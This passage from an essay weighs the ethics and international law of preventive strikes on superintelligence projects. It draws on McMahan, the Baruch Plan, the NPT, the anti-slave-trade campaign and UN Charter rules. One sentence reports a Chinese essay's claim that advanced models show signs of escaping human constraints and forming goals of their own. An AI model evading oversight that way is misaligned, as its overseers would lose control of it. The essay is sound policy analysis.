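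Rodin reaches a similar conclusion by asking when a wrongful attack begins. In his conversation with Gildea, he imagines a killing machine that takes a year to kill its victim after someone pulls the lever. The victim may use force during that year, because the attacker has already acted. But in the film *Minority Report*, the police arrest people for crimes that clairvoyants foresee, sometimes before those people have thought of committing them. Rodin thinks this is wrong even if the clairvoyants are never mistaken, because a person who has taken no step towards an attack has no connection to it that could justify harming them.

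McMahan sets the line earlier and thinks a firm intention to murder someone can be enough to make a person liable to attack. Leaders who are plotting an unjust war are therefore already liable, but preventive bombing seldom hits them. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack* (2013), he argues that ordinary soldiers can be liable too if they chose to join an army knowing that armies sometimes fight unjust wars, and would obey the order to fight one. Not every soldier meets both conditions, since some would refuse and others would have left the army by then.

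An attack that kills people who are not liable needs a different defence, which is that it prevents a much greater evil. McMahan calls this a necessity justification. The deaths from the attack are nearly certain but the evil is only possible, so a government has to discount the evil for its uncertainty. McMahan concludes that only harms "near-apocalyptic in magnitude" would be large enough, and that a preventive war resting on necessity would seldom if ever be justified.

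Catastrophic technologies are near-apocalyptic by definition, so McMahan's own reasoning could permit the proposal. Its supporters can also reply that the builders have already done wrong, that waiting would lose the only chance to stop them, and that a published rule removes the need to guess.

### Is building it already the wrong?

Recent writers on AI have mostly asked whether a preventive attack on an AI project is likely, and few have asked whether it would be just. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* sets out the factors that might push states towards such an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China and the United States probably would not go to war over data centres, since both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses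 how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use advanced AI to dominate them. Such reassurance might calm a rival who fears conquest, but it would not calm one who fears that the Americans will lose control of their own system.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. A group of RAND researchers had called this threat "unilateral and coercive". The article replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because seeking dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war. That is plausible if a government openly means to subjugate its rivals. But as a general rule it has the fault Luban found in the licence for preventive war, because Chinese and American leaders could each claim to be defending themselves against the other's bid for dominance.

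A better version of the reply depends on what the builder does to other people, regardless of what the builder wants. McMahan describes a violent husband who is holding his wife captive. He will leave for military service in two days, and she has good reason to fear that he will kill her before then. Two days' captivity alone would not justify killing him. But it is a wrong he is committing now, it makes the murder easier, and it is evidence that he will commit it. McMahan thinks the captivity and the danger together can justify killing him in his sleep. Tax evasion would not help justify killing him, because it has nothing to do with the danger to her.

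McMahan applies this to Iraq. If Saddam had possessed banned weapons in 2003, he would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire, and the weapons would have been both a cause and a sign of future aggression. Iraq might then have been liable to preventive attack, even though breaking the ceasefire would not have justified a war on its own.

Someone building superintelligence fits this pattern quite well if the warnings are right. According to the argument from imposed risk, it is already wrong to expose everyone to grave danger without their consent, and the project creates that danger. Good intentions do not necessarily excuse the builder. McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-kept car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if nothing else will stop the car from killing him, because she chose to drive and the pedestrian did nothing to cause the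 danger, though McMahan admits that not everyone agrees. Someone who builds a machine that might kill billions takes a much larger risk with other people's lives than the driver did.

This argument only works if the danger is real. McMahan distinguishes between what the facts justify and what a person's evidence justifies. If a project is in fact deadly, engineers who reasonably believed it was safe may still be liable. If it is in fact safe, the engineers have imposed no such danger, and a coalition that bombs them has killed innocent people, however good its evidence seemed. Its leaders might deserve less blame if their mistake was reasonable.

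It is also unclear when the wrong begins. A company that starts a forbidden training run resembles the man who has pulled the lever on Rodin's machine. One that has bought land and poured concrete may only have made a plan, and it could still use the building for something else. So the moral case for force gets stronger as the work goes on, but a coalition that wants to strike early, while few people are on the site, would have to act when that case is weaker.

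### When the chance to act will not last

The usual objection to preventive war is that a distant threat leaves time to try other things, so war can't be the last resort. McMahan replies that force may still be the last resort against a danger that is years away, if nobody will be able to stop it later.

McMahan's example is Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel, and the reactor was about to start operating, after which bombing it would have released radioactive material over a wide area. He thinks Israel reasonably believed it was about to lose its only realistic chance to remove a threat to its existence.

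The argument for acting early is stronger against weapons that a state can use without warning. Armies once had to mobilise before they could invade, which gave the victim some notice. Daalder points out that a government with nuclear missiles can fire them whenever it chooses, so a victim that waits until an attack is imminent may learn of it too late. Daalder and Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive War, A Useful Tool*, therefore want limited force to be available before a state has made enough material for a bomb, but they don't want one country alone to decide when to use it. A superintelligence might leave even less time, because the people who feared it could lose the ability to switch it off.

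This reply answers the objection about time but does not show that the danger is real. President Bush also argued that waiting for threats to materialise fully would mean waiting too long, but Iraq did not pose the kind of threat he described. There was also still time to act, since inspectors were in the country and sanctions were working. The philosopher Henry Shue accepts early force only as the last chance to eliminate a threat that is both certain and massive, according to *Preemption*, Cook's (2010) review of a book Shue edited with Rodin. Byrne, another reviewer of the book, calls Shue's conditions "unrealizable". Certainty is too much to ask about a technology nobody has built, but a coalition that settles for less has to accept that it will sometimes bomb a harmless project.

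### A rule instead of a guess

Walzer's test and Luban's objection both depend on judging what another government means to do. An announced rule could make most of that judgment unnecessary, because inspectors can count chips, measure a building's electricity use and find out whether anyone is running a forbidden computation, but they cannot see whether a leader plans aggression in five years. In the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues defend stating the threat of force for a similar reason. They argue that comparable agreements often leave such threats implicit, but that stating them makes the incentives clearer and allows limits against abuse. Under their draft, the parties would also review each attack.

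A narrow rule of this kind answers much of Luban's objection. India could not use it to justify attacking Pakistan merely because the two are enemies, and a government that didn't build the forbidden technology would have nothing to fear from it. The rule also concerns a deliberate act, as Luban requires. An aggressor could still invent a violation as a pretext, but other governments could check that claim more easily than a claim about intentions.

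Iraq is a warning here too, because a well-known rule was already in place in 2003. The Security Council had forbidden Iraq to possess chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The American government was wrong less about Saddam's intentions than about which weapons he had. With a published rule, a coalition can ask whether a state is breaking it now instead of guessing what the state will do later, but this is an improvement only if the coalition waits for a trustworthy answer. That is why some philosophers, notably Allen Buchanan with the political scientist Robert Keohane, want an institution to check the evidence before anyone attacks.

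A company could also break the rule harmlessly, since MIRI's proposed limit on computing power is well below the dangerous level. Its offence would be closer to the husband's tax fraud than to holding his wife captive. Fines, sanctions and a demand to stop would be fair, but killing would not be, unless the violation was part of a dangerous project. If the state had never joined the treaty, the coalition could not accuse it of breaking a promise and could appeal only to the danger.

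### The people in the building

In an ordinary preventive war, killing soldiers is usually the means of winning, but pilots who bomb a data centre want to destroy chips, and would succeed just as well if the building were empty. Any deaths would be a side effect, and McMahan thinks such deaths are easier to justify than those the attacker needs in order to succeed. This advantage disappears if the pilots must first kill the crews of the air defences, or if the coalition decides to kill the researchers so that they cannot start again.

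The Osirak raid was a small, carefully timed attack on a building, about as favourable a case as a planner could hope for, yet it killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. McMahan mistakenly says that the raid caused no casualties because Israel attacked on a Sunday, when the French engineers were away, and he calls the absence of casualties an important feature of the raid.

Some of the staff at a forbidden data centre might be liable. The scientists who design the system, and the managers who order the work to continue after a warning, know what they are making, but the electricians and cleaners may not. A cook in the canteen is no more responsible for superintelligence than a cook on an army base is for a war, and the families living next door are not responsible at all. McMahan could hold many soldiers liable because they had joined an organisation whose purpose is to fight, but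 someone who took a job repairing the data centre's air conditioners did not choose to do that.

An announced rule helps these people if it comes with a warning they can act on. A coalition could name the site, give a date and strike at night. But a government might hide the warning from its workers or forbid them to leave. Even workers who heard the warning and stayed, perhaps because they needed the wages, would not deserve to die for that.

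The coalition can justify the remaining deaths only by necessity, and that justification becomes too permissive when the possible catastrophe is large enough. Suppose a strike would certainly kill 200 people and stop a project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion. The expected number of lives saved is 8,000, so weighing expected deaths would favour the strike. Yet no intelligence agency can tell a one-in-a-million danger from no danger at all. McMahan expected discounting to rule out nearly every preventive war, but here it would rule out almost none, and even Cheney's 1 per cent threshold would be stricter.

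If the target's government had nuclear weapons, a strike might also start a war that killed hundreds of millions, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely either. Besides a favourable estimate, a coalition therefore needs strong evidence that this particular project is dangerous and good reason to think that the strike would end the danger without starting a worse one.

On McMahan's account, even a justified strike would wrong the innocent people it killed, because it would override rights they had done nothing to lose. He thinks people wronged in this way are owed compensation. A coalition that accepted this would promise before the strike to pay the injured and the families of the dead, including those in the country it bombed.

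## By what right could powerful nations make rules for everyone?

A coalition that compensated the people it bombed would still have to explain why those people had to obey its rule. Suppose most states, including the United States and China, banned superintelligence and a few refused to join. The leaders of a country that refused might agree that nobody should gamble with other people's lives, but still ask what right the United States and China had to make rules for their country.

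Authority hardly matters in an emergency, when anyone may grab the gun from a Russian roulette player. But a coalition enforcing a treaty would also send inspectors into other countries and punish builders whose projects might turn out to be harmless. A bystander has no right to treat strangers like that, so the coalition needs some further authority. It could claim that the states it binds have consented, that the rule protects everyone in danger, that great power brings special responsibilities, or that nobody can stop it.

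### Consent

States usually take on duties to one another by agreeing to them, and a treaty generally binds only its parties. Consent, where it exists, is a strong justification for enforcement. A government that signs a ban, accepts its penalties and then secretly builds the banned technology has little reason to complain when the other members impose those penalties.

Consent gives no authority over a state that refuses it. If a ban needed every state's agreement, the most reckless government would decide how much danger everyone else had to live with.

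A state's signature can also be poor evidence of consent. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), point out that weak states often have no real alternative to joining, and that many governments do not represent their people. They therefore propose further tests: an institution should respect basic human rights, do more good than any feasible alternative, follow its own rules, and have the continuing consent of democratic states. A ban led by the United States and China would need the support of many other democracies to pass the last test, since China is not a democracy.

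### The interests of everyone in danger

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do better than trusting their own judgement would. Every government has reason not to kill everyone on Earth. A government racing a rival is badly placed to judge whether its own AI system is safe, so it may avoid catastrophe more reliably by obeying a common limit. If so, the limit has authority over that government even if the government never agreed to it.

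Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that someone who lives beside me under no common law threatens me by that fact alone, and that I may require him either to join me under law or to move away. On this view, outsiders cannot simply ask to be left alone, and when the danger covers the whole planet, they have nowhere to move and can only join. Yet Kant did not think that states had a right to force one another into a world state, because each already has its own legal order.

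Neither argument explains why two particular governments should write the rule. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) defends the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Superintelligence might kill a woman in Nigeria or cure her, so a ban would affect both her risk of death and her chance of a cure. An appeal to humanity's interests is therefore a much better argument for a body in which most of humanity has a voice than for a pact between two governments.

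### Power

Hedley Bull, a theorist of international relations, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that a great power is a strong state that other states recognise as having special rights and duties in keeping order. The permanent seats on the Security Council rest partly on this idea.

This argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, because no ban could work without the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. The United States and its partners also control the supply of chips. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) notes that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that a single Dutch company makes the machines TSMC needs, and that Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the chips.

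But a duty to act does not give a nation the right to command others. The strongest swimmer on a beach ought to rescue a drowning child, but that does not entitle the swimmer to make rules for everyone else there. On Bull's account, the special rights of great powers also depend on recognition by others, so they rest partly on consent. And the two leading AI powers are responsible first for their own companies, which are creating most of the danger.

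Being able to impose rules on other nations does not give a state the right to do so. Thucydides has the Athenians tell the small island of Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied to arguments of this kind that a right founded on force disappears as soon as someone else is stronger. A state that obeyed a ban only because it was weak would have a strong reason to gain power, and secretly building a superintelligence might look like the quickest way. The right to make rules still depends partly on the ability to enforce them, because an unenforceable rule would not protect anyone.

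### The Baruch Plan

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for controlling them to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch wanted "an international law with teeth in it". Punishment for violators would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

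The Americans would stop making bombs and dispose of their existing ones only once this system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. The Soviet government objected to giving up the veto and to letting foreigners inspect and run its industry. It also expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in the new authority. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

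The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance of taking effect because the Soviet Union opposed it. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch had a good case that all of humanity needed protection, and that a violator should not be able to veto its own punishment. But his plan was weak on who would give up what, and when. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and end its bomb programme while the Americans kept their weapons, and the Americans would always have known how to make more. Dean Acheson, the American official whose committee had drafted an earlier version, thought the provisions on punishment would almost guarantee a Soviet refusal and would add nothing, because punishing a great power means war.

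Fairer terms might also have failed, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb and may never have intended to give it up. In the next few years the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it kept refusing international control. That would have turned an offer made on behalf of humanity into rule by the strongest, and the American nuclear monopoly lasted only three more years.

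### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT relies on consent, and nearly every state has joined it. Its five recognised nuclear powers are the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get the bomb. The other members agreed to forgo the bomb and accept inspections, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. All members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, with no deadline.

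India has always called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, argued in his essay *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the treaty let five countries keep forever the weapons they denied to others. China had made much the same complaint before it joined the treaty in 1992.

The record partly supports Singh. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but none of the five has disarmed or set a date to do so. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen that November, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) links to a report that their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement. Many non-nuclear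 states have lost patience, and in 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

The bargain still benefits non-nuclear states because most of their neighbours don't have the bomb either. A government can resent the privileges of the five and still reasonably prefer a world with nine nuclear powers to one with thirty. But some governments consented under pressure. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes after the United States, which protected them, insisted.

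The treaty therefore gives other states a good claim against a member that cheats but a poor one against India, whose reasons for staying out were not merely excuses. The unfairness also makes the treaty harder to enforce, because governments that think the five have broken their side of the bargain are less willing to help punish another state for a violation.

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a harder case for anyone who thinks consent is always necessary. In the late eighteenth century, British ships carried more enslaved Africans than those of any other country. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and the Royal Navy then spent about sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading.

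Britain first tried to end the slave trade by agreement. Eight European governments condemned the trade at the Congress of Vienna in 1815, though each kept the right to decide when to end it. Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands signed treaties that let British officers search their ships for slaves. France had no such treaty, and when the navy seized a French slave ship, a British court ruled in *Le Louis* (1817) that it had no right to do so in peacetime. The judge, Sir William Scott, detested the trade but would not "procure an eminent good by means that are unlawful".

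Portugal had agreed to stop the slave trade only north of the equator, so in 1839 Parliament lost patience and told the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships anywhere. Brazil had promised in 1826 to end its trade. When the arrangement that allowed British searches lapsed in 1845, Parliament authorised seizures of Brazilian slave ships anyway. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, captured and burned slave ships, and exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil passed an effective ban within months. Traders had landed more than 50,000 captives a year there in the late 1840s, but almost none within a few years of the ban. Historians disagree about how much of this decline was due to the navy and how much to Brazilian politics.

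The usual estimate is that the Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron seized about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. That was only about one in twenty of the roughly three million captives taken aboard slave ships in the decades after 1807. Many of those rescued were not fully free, because British officials put them into long apprenticeships, the army or indentured work in the Caribbean. Still, Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade and that it cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, which makes it hard to dismiss as disguised self-interest.

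Hardly anyone today thinks Brazil's refusal gave its slave traders a right to continue. The enslaved people on their ships had not consented either, and their claim to freedom was stronger than Brazil's claim to independence. So a state's refusal to accept a rule does not always make it wrong to enforce that rule against it.

But a naval officer who boarded a slave ship could see the victims and, like the bystander who grabs the gun, needed no special authority to know that a wrong was taking place. An inspector who finds a computer running above a treaty's limit sees no victims. The British precedent therefore supports using force against a non-party to stop an obvious and terrible wrong, but gives much less support to enforcing a precautionary limit whose purpose the non-party disputes.

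Britain was also much rougher with weak states than with strong ones. France withdrew from its search agreements in the 1840s, and the United States refused to allow searches until 1862, and many slavers therefore flew the American flag. Britain raided neither country's harbours, but its navy attacked Lagos in 1851, partly to suppress the slave trade, and Britain annexed it ten years later.

### Hierarchy

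The legal scholar Gerry Simpson argues in *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) that since 1815 states have been formally equal under international law, but great powers have held special privileges in its institutions, and states treated as outlaws have had fewer protections than the rest. The clearest privilege is the veto in the UN Security Council. A ban on superintelligence could easily create another if the states that wrote it also ran the inspections, read the intelligence and decided who was a rogue.

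After the Cold War, and more insistently after 2001, some liberal writers proposed giving democracies special rights to use force against other kinds of state. In *Liberal hierarchy and the licence to use force*, Christian Reus-Smit (2005) criticises these proposals and defends the equal legal standing of states. His worry also applies to the argument that an AI data centre is acceptable in a democracy but a target in a dictatorship. If the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, the builder's form of government makes little difference to that danger.

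The best reply is that unequal states can still make fair rules if the powerful ones bind themselves first and share the benefits. Britain gave up its own slave trade before it interfered with other countries', which is a large part of why its campaign against the trade is judged more favorably than its empire. By contrast, the United States offered in 1946 to disarm last, and the five nuclear powers of the NPT asked other states to give up the bomb at once while promising to negotiate about their own.

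Rules on superintelligence would have a better starting point than rules on nuclear weapons did, because no country has superintelligence yet. The United States and China could stop their largest training runs and admit foreign inspectors before asking anything of other countries, and they would give up more than anyone else. A ban would still leave them with the best lawful AI and most of the chips. *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models, 86 per cent of AI start-ups and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. A freeze that preserved those shares would look to much of the world like another NPT. Sharing the benefits would mean giving poorer countries access to safe systems and the computing power to run them, and seats on the body that sets the limit.

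A coalition that did all this would have a respectable claim to bind outsiders. It could point to the danger to everyone as the reason for having a rule, and to the agreement of most states, representing most of the people in danger, as the reason for choosing this one. Its power would determine how much it had to contribute, but would not strengthen its right to make the rule. A government that still refused could no longer fairly object that the coalition was a privileged club. It could still argue that the technology was safe, and the coalition should seriously consider that argument.

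### How much agreement there is on superintelligence

No such coalition exists as of early December 2026. Neither the United States nor China has endorsed a ban on superintelligence, and most governments that want international rules on AI are asking for tests and information.

The broadest recent statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came from Norway and Finland on 21 September and was published by the President of the Republic of Finland. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, support verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability levels. It contains no ban or penalties. The 22 leaders who signed it came from the European Commission and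 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states.

The General Assembly's annual debate opened the next day. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) reports that António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, drawing on a United Nations scientific report that found a slight but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. President Trump, speaking less than an hour later, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and compared the people who fear it to those who had warned about global warming. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) also quotes his refusal to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

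Some of the people building the technology were more worried than he was. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the United Nations that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Amodei and Sam Altman briefed the Security Council, but according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), they asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

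In May, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September the two countries agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a direct line for reporting incidents. The American name for the dialogue, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all of it. The Chinese version of the announcement says "AI".

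Before the two presidents met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an interview afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. That is welcome, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposed any "globalist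 regulation" of AI and said, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026).

China's position is closer to the proposal on the danger of AI than on how to deal with it. In a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, Qing Yuan warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Qing Yuan calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross and for AI that always remains under human control, but also insists that each state may choose its own way of governing AI. The essay rejects a single model of regulation, one-sided export controls and small clubs that bypass the United Nations. It suggests building trust first through uncontroversial projects such as disaster relief and climate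 warnings.

The complaint is about clubs that exclude China, and Beijing might feel differently about one it had helped found. Still, a government with these views would find it hard to justify forcing a limit on a country that had rejected it.

Support for a ban comes mostly from outside governments. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have called for binding limits on superintelligence, some of them for a ban. In the United States, Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, have both called for a ban. Miotti wants the members of a treaty to deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, and doesn't mention military force. He admits that the US government has little interest in international cooperation, but says people were just as pessimistic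 about nuclear non-proliferation. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, wants every country to halt the most dangerous work at home without waiting for a treaty, and to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

Some American strategists are preparing for a world without common rules. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, is about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. It recommends talks with China, but also advises the US government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing such a system, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. An American attack on those terms would not enforce a ban, because the United States would be trying to obtain the same technology it was denying to China.

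## What does international law allow today?

An American attack to prevent China from obtaining superintelligence would be illegal under present law. An attack by a coalition with better motives would also be illegal in most circumstances. No treaty forbids building superintelligence. The United Nations Charter, which binds nearly every state, forbids its members to attack one another except in a few circumstances. A coalition could lawfully destroy a data centre only if the attack fell under one of these exceptions.

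### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars states from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Some lawyers have argued that this does not cover a quick raid that takes no territory and topples no government. Britain made a similar argument at the International Court of Justice, the main UN court, after its warships swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. It said it had threatened neither Albania's territory nor its independence. The court rejected this defence in 1949 and remarked that such a right of intervention would in practice belong to the most powerful states.

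D'Alessandra (2026) explains in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* that the ban on aggression is also a peremptory norm, meaning that states cannot set it aside by agreement. An aggressor must stop and make amends, and other states may not help it or recognise its gains. Leaders who start a large war of aggression can be personally guilty of a crime, though no international court has tried anyone for this since the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials after the Second World War.

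The ban also covers threats. In 1996 the Court advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. This is awkward for the proposal, because the moral argument requires a coalition to warn builders before striking, and if the strike would be illegal, the warning probably is too.

*Attacking Big Data* (2024), a Lieber Institute article by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions to the ban on the use of force. A state may use force if the target state consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

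### What the Security Council could authorise

Only the UN Security Council can authorise force against an unwilling state that has not attacked anyone and is not about to. Articles 39 to 42 of the UN Charter set out the Council's powers.

| Article | What the Council may do | How it could use this power against a superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Find that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Declare the project a threat to the peace |
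| 40 | Call for temporary steps while it deliberates | Call on the builder to switch off its chips and admit inspectors |
| 41 | Impose measures short of force | Forbid all states to sell the builder chips |
| 42 | Authorise military action if measures short of force have failed or would be inadequate | Let willing states destroy the data centre |

Article 42 of the UN Charter sets a condition close to the proposal's requirement that force be a last resort. The Security Council can authorize force without waiting for sanctions to fail if it judges that they would be inadequate, so it could approve a strike on a project that would finish before sanctions had any effect.

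Under the UN Charter, members were to put forces at the Security Council's disposal, but they never did, so the Council authorises willing states to act instead. After Iraq conquered Kuwait in 1990, Resolution 678 gave it until 15 January 1991 to leave, and allowed states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" after that date. Iraq therefore knew what it had to do, and by when, to avoid the war.

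The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace," so the Security Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as one. In 1992 its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and in 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was one, though nobody had started it deliberately. The Council could therefore act against a dangerous project even if its builders meant well, which would be hard under a test based on hostile intent.

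The UN Security Council could also apply a ban to states that had never signed one. Resolution 1540, which the Council passed unanimously in 2004, requires every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, and to control the materials for them. India, Israel and Pakistan have to obey it even though they never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments complained at the time that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for the whole world. A similar resolution could require every state to stop large unmonitored AI training runs on its territory.

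Resolution 1540 does not authorise force or cover governments' own arsenals. The Security Council went further in 2006, when it imposed sanctions on North Korea and ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons, even though the country had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. But the Council has never explicitly authorised force just to stop a state from building a weapon. The United States and Britain claimed in 2003 that resolutions from the time of the Gulf War still allowed them to invade Iraq, but most international lawyers disagreed.

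International law would permit nearly everything in the proposal if the UN Security Council agreed to it. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Any of these five permanent members can veto action against itself, so the Council could not authorise a strike on an American or Chinese data centre over that country's objection. If the United States and China led the coalition, they would not veto its proposals, but Russia might still use its veto to protect an ally.

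No state has a veto in the General Assembly, which in 1950 gave itself the power to recommend collective action when the Security Council is deadlocked. These recommendations are not binding, and the 1950 resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, neither of which covers building a data centre.

### Why a treaty cannot bind outsiders

A coalition blocked by a veto might try to rely on its own treaty. Article I of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would require members to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent development "by and within non-Party states". MIRI describes a similar duty in its own draft, but members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. Under the enforcement article of the If Anyone Builds It draft, members would also agree not to treat one another's Protective Actions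 as aggression.

Those promises would bind the states that made them. But under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for an outside state without its consent. If the United States and China agreed that bombing a North Korean data centre was not aggression, neither could complain if the other did it, but North Korea still could.

The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, and the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicted with a peremptory norm when states concluded it. States cannot save such a treaty by removing the offending clause. A badly drafted clause on bombing states that have not joined could therefore void the inspections and limits on computing power too. The If Anyone Builds It draft avoids openly contradicting these rules by presenting attacks as self-defence, so its legality depends on whether they really would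 be self-defence.

The coalition also could not solve the problem by threatening the last few states with force to make them join. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force is void. Economic pressure does not void a treaty.

A ban could eventually bind states that never joined it by becoming customary law, which grows out of what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. That usually takes years, and a state that objects from the beginning can generally stay exempt. Even a customary ban on building superintelligence would not give states a right to bomb those who broke it.

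A treaty can affect outsiders more through trade. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-member states. Scher and colleagues cite similar restrictions in the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, as well as the Western embargo on technology for the Communist bloc during the Cold War. Outsiders could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor their use, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could forbid renting too. Members need no permission from outsiders for this, because they are only deciding what to sell.

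Some sabotage may also be lawful. Corn and Jensen thought that if the United States secretly corrupted the data China uses to train its AI, this would probably not amount to force, although it could break a separate rule against coercing another state in matters that are its own to decide. Their conclusion would not cover a cyberattack that caused the kind of physical damage a bomb does. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in an Iranian uranium plant, counted as force, though according to the Lieber Institute article, no state has said so.

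### Consenting beforehand to an attack

A government may lawfully allow foreign forces to operate on its territory, so states that join the treaty are in a different position from outsiders. It is less clear whether a government can agree now to let other members bomb it in ten years if it cheats.

States have signed clauses of roughly this kind. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to "take action" to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded the island in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there. Cyprus argued that "action" could not include military force, because the UN Charter would override any treaty that allowed it.

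The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In December 2015 the Union's security council approved sending 5,000 troops to Burundi, and threatened to use this power if the government would not admit them. Burundi refused, and the next month the Union's leaders decided not to send the troops.

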